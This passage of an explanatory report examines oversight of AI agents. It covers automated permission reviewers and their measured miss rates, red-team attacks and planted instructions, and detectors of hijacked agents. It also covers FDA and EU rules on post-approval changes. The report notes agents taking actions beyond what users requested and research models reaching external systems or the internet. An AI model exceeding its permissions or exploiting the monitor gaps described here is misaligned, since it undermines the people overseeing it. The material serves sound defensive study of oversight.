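The two companies ran most of the tests themselves. In a two-week trial, however, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into real coding sessions to see whether auto mode would block them. *Red-teaming auto mode* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the methods, but the miss rates come from Anthropic.

| System and test material | Who ran the test | Result |
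|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | Anthropic | Blocked 0.4% of safe actions |
| Auto mode: 52 real actions that went dangerously beyond the request | Anthropic | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode: 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Anthropic | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto mode: attacks inserted into coding sessions | Apollo Research | Missed 12%, then 7% after improvements |
| Auto-review: real requests that users had approved | Trębacz and colleagues | Refused 0.9% |
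| Auto-review: invented actions that went beyond the request | Trębacz and colleagues | Missed 9.7% |
| Auto-review: invented attacks through planted instructions | Trębacz and colleagues | Missed 0.7% |

The 52 real actions are the most realistic test of whether the classifier catches danger, because Claude attempted them. But with so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since then. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action.

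Much of the miss rate comes from reducing false alarms. The quick first check alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of safe actions, or about 850 in 10,000. The detailed second check cuts that number to about 40 but raises the miss rate to 17%. Sending all 850 to a person would bring back the frequent prompts that auto mode was meant to end.

After Apollo's first round, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both old and new attacks. Because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

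Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to plant hostile instructions in material that agents read. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. But even without it, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves resisted almost all of them. The test gives more evidence about OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, which reduced successful attacks with GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, or by about 69%. OpenAI has since released a new version.

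Among the flagged sessions described earlier, serious unrequested harm was also less common in auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity, but users chose their own mode, so the gap may not be due to the mode itself.

### What sorting by risk leaves out

Both systems sort actions mainly by risk. They check whether an action could cause serious harm and whether the user wanted it, but not whether anyone has seen the agent do anything like it before. A new capability can therefore stay hidden as long as the agent uses it harmlessly.

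Suppose the office manager's calendar agent first uses its new power to invite one colleague to a routine meeting. An automated reviewer would rightly allow this, and the manager would not be told. After a month of harmless invitations, the agent tries to invite all forty clients. If the reviewer blocks that, she first learns about the power when she has to judge a dangerous use of it, and if the reviewer misses it, she learns from the clients after the invitations have gone out.

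Users also have little influence over this sorting. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that people often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that offered little transparency or control.

### Reviewing novel paths

A *novel path* is an action, or a sequence of actions, of a kind that no reviewer has yet examined for this agent. Software could direct people's attention to novel paths as follows:

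1. It describes each action by its tool, its target and the data involved, such as "calendar tool, staff, free times".
2. It looks for this combination in a record of those that a person has already reviewed.
3. If the combination is on record, the action goes through the usual risk check.
4. If not, the action waits for a person, and her decision goes on record.

The agent's first invitation to a colleague would appear as "calendar tool, staff, invitation", a combination not yet on record. The manager would learn about this ability from a harmless example and could decide what else the agent may do with it.

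Novelty can be checked against records, whereas people can disagree about risk. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes and label 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Simulated reviewers may disagree more or less than real ones, but any company that sorts actions by risk has to choose whose judgment of risk to use.

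Someone also has to decide how finely the record divides targets and data. If each client counts as a separate target, the manager gets a prompt for every new client. If all outside addresses count as one target, her approval of an invitation to a client also covers one to a journalist. The record has to include each tool's fingerprint, as in pinning, so that old approvals lapse when the tool changes.

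An invented example shows how much reviewing novel actions could help. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 200 (2%) are novel and 10 are dangerous. Seven of the dangerous actions are novel. Reviewers who examine the 200 novel actions will see all seven, while reviewers who examine 200 actions at random will see an average of 0.2 dangerous actions a day (10 × 200 ÷ 10,000), or one every five days.

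The advantage depends on how many of the dangerous actions are novel. If only one of the ten were novel, the novel actions would still contain five times as many dangerous ones as a random sample of the same size. If danger were unrelated to novelty, reviewing novel actions would be no better than reviewing a random sample.

Selecting actions for review by novelty is not necessarily better than selecting them by risk. If auto mode's rates of 17% misses and 0.4% false alarms applied here, it would block 8.3 of the ten dangerous actions, with about 40 false alarms. Novelty review would show a person only 7 of the ten, along with 193 harmless requests. It is mainly useful as an addition to a risk check. The classifier would miss 1.7 dangerous actions, and if 70% of those were novel, people would see 1.2 of them. They might see more if the classifier is worst at judging unfamiliar powers.

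### First-use approval in existing systems

With *first-use approval*, a person decides whether to allow an action the first time an agent attempts it, and the system applies that decision to later requests. Among the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, IsolateGPT and GAAP work this way. The survey found that research systems rarely let users change their policies over time, although the commercial agents did. If users can't change a policy, a careless first decision lasts indefinitely.

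Anthropic's Claude Code has one prompt of this kind, which appears the first time the agent uses its file tools outside the folders it is working in. The user can keep allowing this, block it from then on, or decide again next time. If she chooses to keep allowing it, the prompt never returns, so that one answer covers every outside folder.

OpenAI (2026) applies a similar idea to internet addresses. Its own staff's agents can contact expected addresses, are blocked from certain others and need approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex users can also choose a stricter setting that makes the agent ask before running any command outside a trusted set. These lists sort by familiarity, but an address or command can be listed without anyone having reviewed what a particular agent does with it.

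*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that uses a user's earlier decisions to predict how she would answer a permission request. The system has trouble when the user is new, when her circumstances have changed, or when the agent takes a novel path for which there may be no comparable decision. The study also found that people became much less willing to grant permissions after an agent had made a mistake, so an old approval may no longer reflect what they want.

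### Detecting novelty automatically

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) learns an agent's normal behavior from records of its past runs, including where each value in a request came from. It compares new actions with these patterns and checks that sensitive values come from trusted sources. Novelty is a useful signal here, but a language model judges the few cases that remain unclear, so the people responsible may still not learn that the agent can do something new.

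Software that learns from past behaviour can also mistake something unfamiliar for something dangerous. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors to find sessions in which an attacker had taken control of an agent. They then hid the names of more and more tools, so that the detectors treated those tools as unknown.

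| Detector | False alarms when all tools were known | False alarms when no tools were known |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of each tool, combined with general behaviour | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Order in which the agent used its tools | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| The same, trained with some tool names hidden | 5.3–7.0% | 5.3–7.0% |

When only about half of the tool use involved known tools, the more sophisticated detectors no longer did better than a simpler one that ignored tool names. Hiding some tool names during training kept false alarms low, but the detector still became worse at telling hijacked sessions from harmless ones. These detectors examined finished sessions, so they could not have stopped an action.

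Even with familiar tools, most alerts were false when attacks were rare. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, the first detector in the table would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. Companies should therefore tell reviewers when a tool is new instead of warning them of an attack, because the notice would always be correct and the warning would usually be wrong.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) treats unknown capabilities more strictly. It checks each request against a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and blocks tools whose effects it cannot determine. On a benchmark of simulated tasks, agents without the guard carried out at least 33 requests that the policy forbids. The guard stopped 1,702 requests, and none of them went through. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard. When the guard gave feedback with its refusals, they completed 70.9%, a difference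 that could be due to chance. When it refused without feedback, they completed 68.9%.

This is a safe response to silent expansion, but it would not suit every agent. *LEANGUARD* cannot determine the effect of some tools, including shell commands, which coding agents use constantly. A company could instead send each unknown tool to a person once and record the decision.

### Familiar steps in a new order

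A record of single actions misses harm that comes from their order. For example, an agent might read a director's diary and then post her whereabouts on the company's public page. If a person has already reviewed both kinds of action, and the software labels the post only as "public page, company news", both steps are already on record, so nobody is prompted to review them.

Fixing this by recording sequences as well would again flood people with prompts. 200 recorded combinations allow 8 million sequences of three, so most ordinary work would contain a sequence that nobody had reviewed.

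Tracking where data comes from is more practical. If the software notes that the post contains information from the diary, the action becomes "public page, director's diary", a combination that is not on record. The records that *Agent-Sentry* keeps could support this. Tracking becomes harder when the agent paraphrases the information.

Software can also apply rules that depend on earlier steps, such as "after reading a private diary, do not publish without asking". *Tether* (2026) does this for coding agents by observing the effects of their commands on the operating system. In tests on two benchmarks, it caught every violation and raised false alarms in 2.3% to 5.0% of cases. These figures cover only work whose actions *Tether* can model. Someone also has to think of each rule in advance, so the rules can catch a new route to a known danger but would miss a danger nobody has thought of.

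### How many exceptions people can examine

Even a short list of exceptions uses up attention. Turan models this by assuming that a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to some number of reviews, the capacity *C*. After that, her reliability *r* falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of reviews so far. With a capacity of 25, she catches half of the dangers by her 50th review and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

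Turan simulated such a reviewer on the 125 actions. With a capacity of 25, sending the reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% of the actions reduced this to 42%. For other capacities, the best share to send was between 64% and 72%. These shares are high because Turan had labelled an unusually large part of the test set, 83 of the 125 actions (66%), as needing approval or a block. The result therefore does not mean that people should review two thirds of an agent's ordinary work.

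This is a model, not a study of people, and it assumes that attention declines, so it isn't evidence of a decline. It is useful for working out what follows if attention is limited. In the earlier example, a single reviewer with a capacity of 50 who examined the 200 novel actions would catch 3.3 of the 7 dangerous ones, if they were spread evenly through the day. If she managed to review all 10,000 actions, she would catch only 2.1 of 10. If the minimum catch rate were 5%, about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused late in a session, she would catch 2.8 and 0.6 respectively.

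In the model, four reviewers with 50 novel actions each would catch all seven. Real reviewers would do worse, because even at the start of a session Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. Still, the calculation suggests that a company should escalate only as many actions as its reviewers can examine properly. If there are more novel actions than that, it can hold back the riskiest until someone has time and keep the other new powers switched off.

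### Losing sight of routine work

The main objection to reviewing only exceptions is that people lose the context they need to judge them. A manager who never sees her agent's ordinary work doesn't know which clients it usually contacts or what it normally writes to them. When the agent asks to send an unusual message, she can't tell how unusual it is. Bainbridge's argument about unpractised operators supports this objection, as does Endsley and Kiris's experiment.

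Companies can respond by having reviewers also examine a random sample of routine actions, to keep their mental models of the agent up to date. The sample would catch very little danger by itself. In the example, 3 of the 9,800 familiar actions are dangerous, so a reviewer who examined 20 a day would find a dangerous one about once every 163 days. Reviewers could also learn from the sample that the record is too coarse, for instance if actions labelled "company news" turn out to contain personal details.

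Sampling routine actions takes attention away from the exceptions. A reviewer who can examine 50 actions properly and uses 20 of those reviews on routine work has 30 left for novel paths. Showing some context with each exception, such as the last three things the agent did with the same tool, may take less attention. A company could compare the two methods by planting harmless test errors among the exceptions, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. No published study appears to have done this for agents.

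### When the automated reviewer has not been told either

Auto mode's block rate did not fall in long sessions, but an automated reviewer can still have outdated information. Anthropic has added new kinds of blocked action in at least seven versions of Claude Code. Before each addition, the classifier had to rely on its more general rules to identify those actions as dangerous. Stored permissions for one of Claude Code's newer tools also kept some actions from reaching the classifier until Anthropic fixed this in a later version.

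A model upgrade that gives the agent new skills but leaves the reviewer unchanged may also weaken review. Auto mode's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, even if the user has chosen a more capable model for the agent. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at detecting risk and at understanding what the user wanted.

Automated reviewers can also rely on a tool's name. Abbasi and colleagues tested a monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's goal. When they hid the tools' names, the chance that the monitor ranked a hijacked session as more suspicious than a harmless one fell from 86% to 77%. A calendar tool that keeps its name after gaining the ability to send invitations poses a different problem. Its name is visible but misleading, so the monitor might make the same mistake as the manager.

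A sandbox gives some protection even when reviewers don't know about an agent's new capability. An agent without internet access cannot send data to the internet, however skilled it becomes. But OpenAI points out that Auto-review examines only actions for which the agent requests permission to cross a boundary, so it does not check a new skill that the agent uses inside the sandbox. A calendar tool that runs on its supplier's server can also gain capabilities while the boundary around the agent stays the same.

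Capability-change alerts should therefore go to automated reviewers as well as people. Companies can already add their own instructions to both auto mode and Auto-review. For the office manager's agent, her company might add that the calendar tool can now send invitations but she has approved it only for reading. The software could generate this text from the same comparison of tool definitions that produces her alert, and remove it once she has decided.

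## Medical devices that may change after approval

Alerts and renewed consent deal with each change as it happens. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, also lets companies get some changes approved in advance. For example, a company that sells software for reading scans may want to retrain it every year on new images. Normally the company would need the FDA's permission for every change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a *predetermined change control plan*, the company describes the planned changes when it applies to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the device and the plan together.

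### What a plan contains

Congress provided the legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a change that follows an authorised plan needs no new application, even if it would otherwise require one. The section covers all kinds of device, and the FDA has drafted guidance for devices in general. Its advice on AI is in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current version, which the FDA issued in August 2025, recommends the same three parts:

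- a description of each planned change, including how often the company expects to make it and whether software or people will carry it out;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, with the pass mark for each test set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The FDA recommends that a company's plan for changing a device after approval contain only a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. Suitable changes include improving accuracy with more training data or supporting another make of scanner. The device must keep its intended use. If an update fails its test and the company cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it should record the failure and not release the update.

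One of the agency's hypothetical examples is an intensive care alarm that sounds when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the company to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects about as many real emergencies. If a retrained version passes the tests, the company can release it to hospitals without a new application. In a second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The plan did not mention this ability or how to test it, so the company must apply again before offering the device for that use.

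The second scenario resembles an agent that gains a skill from a better model while its tools stay the same, except that the company in the example noticed the new ability. Tests that count false alarms might not reveal a skill nobody was looking for.

Plans are optional, officials said in a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), and each covers only the version of the device it was authorised with. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that most changes to a plan require a new submission. If a company departs from its plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek to have it seized. A similar rule for aircraft would have required Boeing either to cover the increase in MCAS's power in a plan or to submit the change to the FAA for a new review.

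### What users learn after an update

The FDA recommends that companies disclose an authorised plan on the device's label, so that users know updates may change the device's performance, its inputs or how they should use it. After an update, the label should describe what changed, how well the device now performs and the evidence for the change. It should not describe planned changes that are not yet in the user's version. The agency can make such labelling a condition of approving the plan. It can also require companies to notify users if a device does not work as the plan intended.

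The agency also suggests questions for companies to answer in their plans, though a company does not have to answer yes. For instance, can users read the new label before they install an update, and can they refuse the update? Can the company return devices to an earlier version? Will it run earlier patients' data through the new model, and tell those patients if the result would have been meaningfully different?

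A doctor may not have to agree to a device update, unlike a Chrome user whose extension requests new permissions. Even if the update comes with a new label, the doctors who rely on the device may never hear of the change if the hospital's IT department installs the update and files the label.

### An update to software that reads lung scans

Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that is hard to tell apart from more than 200 other lung diseases. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. The first version used only CT scans. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If the breathing measurement is missing, the software uses the first version.

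*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of both versions of Fibresolve on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve. The new version had to meet the same minimum standards as the original, identifying more than 30% of patients with the disease and ruling it out in more than 80% of the others. The plan also required evidence that neither figure had fallen by 10 percentage points or more.

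| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it identified (of 83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it whom it correctly ruled out (of 217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The second version passed, although the improvement could be due to chance. It was also highly compatible with the first. The two versions disagreed about only 10 patients, and the totals imply that the new one was right about 8 of them and the old one about 2. So the new version was right in 220 of the 222 cases that the old one got right, a compatibility score of 0.99, far higher than for the ordinary updates that Bansal and colleagues tested. A doctor who had learned when to trust the first version of Fibresolve would have little to relearn, partly because the second version contains the first.

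The test uses the same 300 patients the company used to get the first version authorised, and their records date from 2005 to 2018. Reusing them makes the comparison between versions precise, but the test doesn't show how well the update works in hospitals today. The margin of 10 points is also generous, because in a large enough test, an update that lowered the detection rate from 41% to 32% could still pass, even though it would find about a fifth fewer patients.

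The update improved Fibresolve's performance on its existing task without adding a new one. The change is therefore closer to those in the experiments with updated advisers than to a calendar tool learning to send invitations.

### How common plans are, and what critics fear

The number of AI devices authorised in the United States grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a plan, and calls for studies that follow devices after they go on sale. No published study appears to compare the safety of devices with and without plans, so the case for plans rests mostly on their design and on single tests like Fibresolve's.

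*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* describes a common worry that a device that keeps learning could drift away from the version the FDA reviewed. The agency suggests that companies limit automatic updates and monitor devices in use. It also wants them to compare each new version with both the original and the latest one. Without the comparison to the original, small losses could accumulate. Five updates that each lowered accuracy by 3 points would lower it by 15 in total, even if each looked acceptable next to the version before it.

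Some people who commented on the draft guidance asked the FDA to accept more kinds of change, and the agency added some to the final version. Most comments were requests for clarification, for example about what to tell users and how to monitor devices on the market.

A change that follows its approved plan can still cause problems in other systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a hospital that connects several AI systems. One estimates each patient's risk from an operation, a second uses that score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds after surgery. The company that makes the first system recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. A given score now means something slightly different, but the other two systems were designed around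 the old scores, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed them.

The FDA's questions for companies cover testing a device together with equipment that depends on it, but a company can test only the combinations it knows about. This problem is larger for agents, because the supplier of a tool may not know which agents use it or what they do with the results.

### The European rule on changed systems

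The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes. Article 14 requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to understand it, but their understanding can become outdated when the system changes. Separate provisions determine when a changed system needs a new *conformity assessment*, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

Under Article 3(23), a change after the system goes on sale is a *substantial modification* if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4) then requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

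*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be, and calls the FDA's plan the most developed model elsewhere. Providers can therefore choose how broadly to define the first assessment, and CERRE notes that a broad definition can let them avoid some later ones. Browser developers have the same incentive to request broad permissions at the start.

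These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission says their start has been postponed to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. EU governments gave the delay their final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Gardhouse and colleagues.

### Whether a new tool is a substantial modification

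CERRE lists the "addition of external tools" among the changes that may alter a system's risks and so affect its compliance, along with new data sources and revised instructions that unlock new capabilities. For a high-risk agent, the effect of a new tool depends on what the original assessment covered. Suppose an agent ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use, and a new tool lets it send rejections. A recruiter can correct a ranking before anyone acts on it but cannot take back an e-mail. If the provider assessed the agent only for ranking, the new tool probably affects compliance with the rules on human oversight. If the assessment already covered sending messages, the provider may not need a new assessment.

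*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) is stricter, concluding that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. It says a provider's first task is a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. The inventory would also help detect silent expansion, because a company cannot tell that an action is new without a list of the old ones.

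The office manager's calendar agent is probably not high-risk, so nobody has to assess it, and there is no approved version to compare the update with. CERRE sees this as a general problem with agents built on general-purpose models. Such an agent could also enter a high-risk field by itself, for example if someone asks it to tidy a folder of job applications and it starts ranking the applicants. The Act makes whoever changes a system's purpose responsible for it as a provider, but in this example nobody decided to change it.

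The Act also does little to ensure that providers learn of changes to their systems. Companies that supply tools for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access needed for compliance. But CERRE finds no direct duty for third parties to tell the original provider when they modify a system.

CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether small updates together amount to a substantial modification. It also warns that defining the term too broadly would discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition, were among the members that supported or contributed to the series of papers, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own.

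### OpenAI's reviews between stages

AI companies can also set review points for themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a rule that a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. In August, it had announced tighter limits on network access and permissions in its research systems because another unreleased model had reached external systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

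A review between stages happens just before more people use a model, which is a sensible time to look for new abilities. It would not have caught the September problem, because that model gained access while still in research. It would also miss a tool that someone connects to a model staff already use. For changes within a stage, a company needs technical limits, such as OpenAI's current rule that frontier training has no live internet access, or a review that the change itself triggers.

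### Plans for agents that use other companies' tools

The FDA's approach works because one company writes the plan, makes the changes, runs the tests and answers to the regulator. An agent's maker is in a similar position when it replaces the underlying model or updates its own tools. It can write the tests before making the change and withhold any version that fails.

The maker of the office agent has much less control over tools from other suppliers. It cannot describe next year's calendar update, because the calendar company has not designed that update yet. It also could not list every possible change, because tool suppliers make so many. Testing is harder too, because testing a live tool can have real effects, whereas Fibresolve's makers could compare its answers with 300 known diagnoses without affecting any patient.

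A plan for such an agent would therefore have to describe classes of change and block everything else until someone reviews it. For the office agent, it might look like this:

| Change | What the plan allows |
|---|---|
| A new model replaces the old one | Use it after it passes a fixed set of tasks, including some it should refuse |
| The calendar tool stops accepting some requests | Continue without asking |
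| The calendar tool can filter appointments by date | Continue if a check confirms that the tool can still only read |
| The calendar tool can send invitations | Keep sending off until the manager approves it |
| Another company buys the calendar tool | Stop using the tool until someone has reviewed the new owner |

The second row follows the rule from Ameur and colleagues. With a plan like this, the manager would have fewer questions to answer, and most would concern real changes in what the agent can do. She would also set the limits before an unfinished task gives her a reason to say yes.

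The plan would still depend on someone detecting each change and putting it in the right row. A supplier can change the program behind a tool without changing the tool's definition, and the tests for a new model may miss a skill that no one thought to test for. The agent's maker could reduce the first risk with a contract that requires the calendar company to announce new functions and deliver them switched off. Large customers might get such terms, but a small office using a free tool probably would not.

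The plan should also have an end date. After a year, the agent may be very different from the one the manager approved, even if every change followed the plan. Comparing it with the original version, as the FDA recommends for devices, would show her how much it has changed in total.
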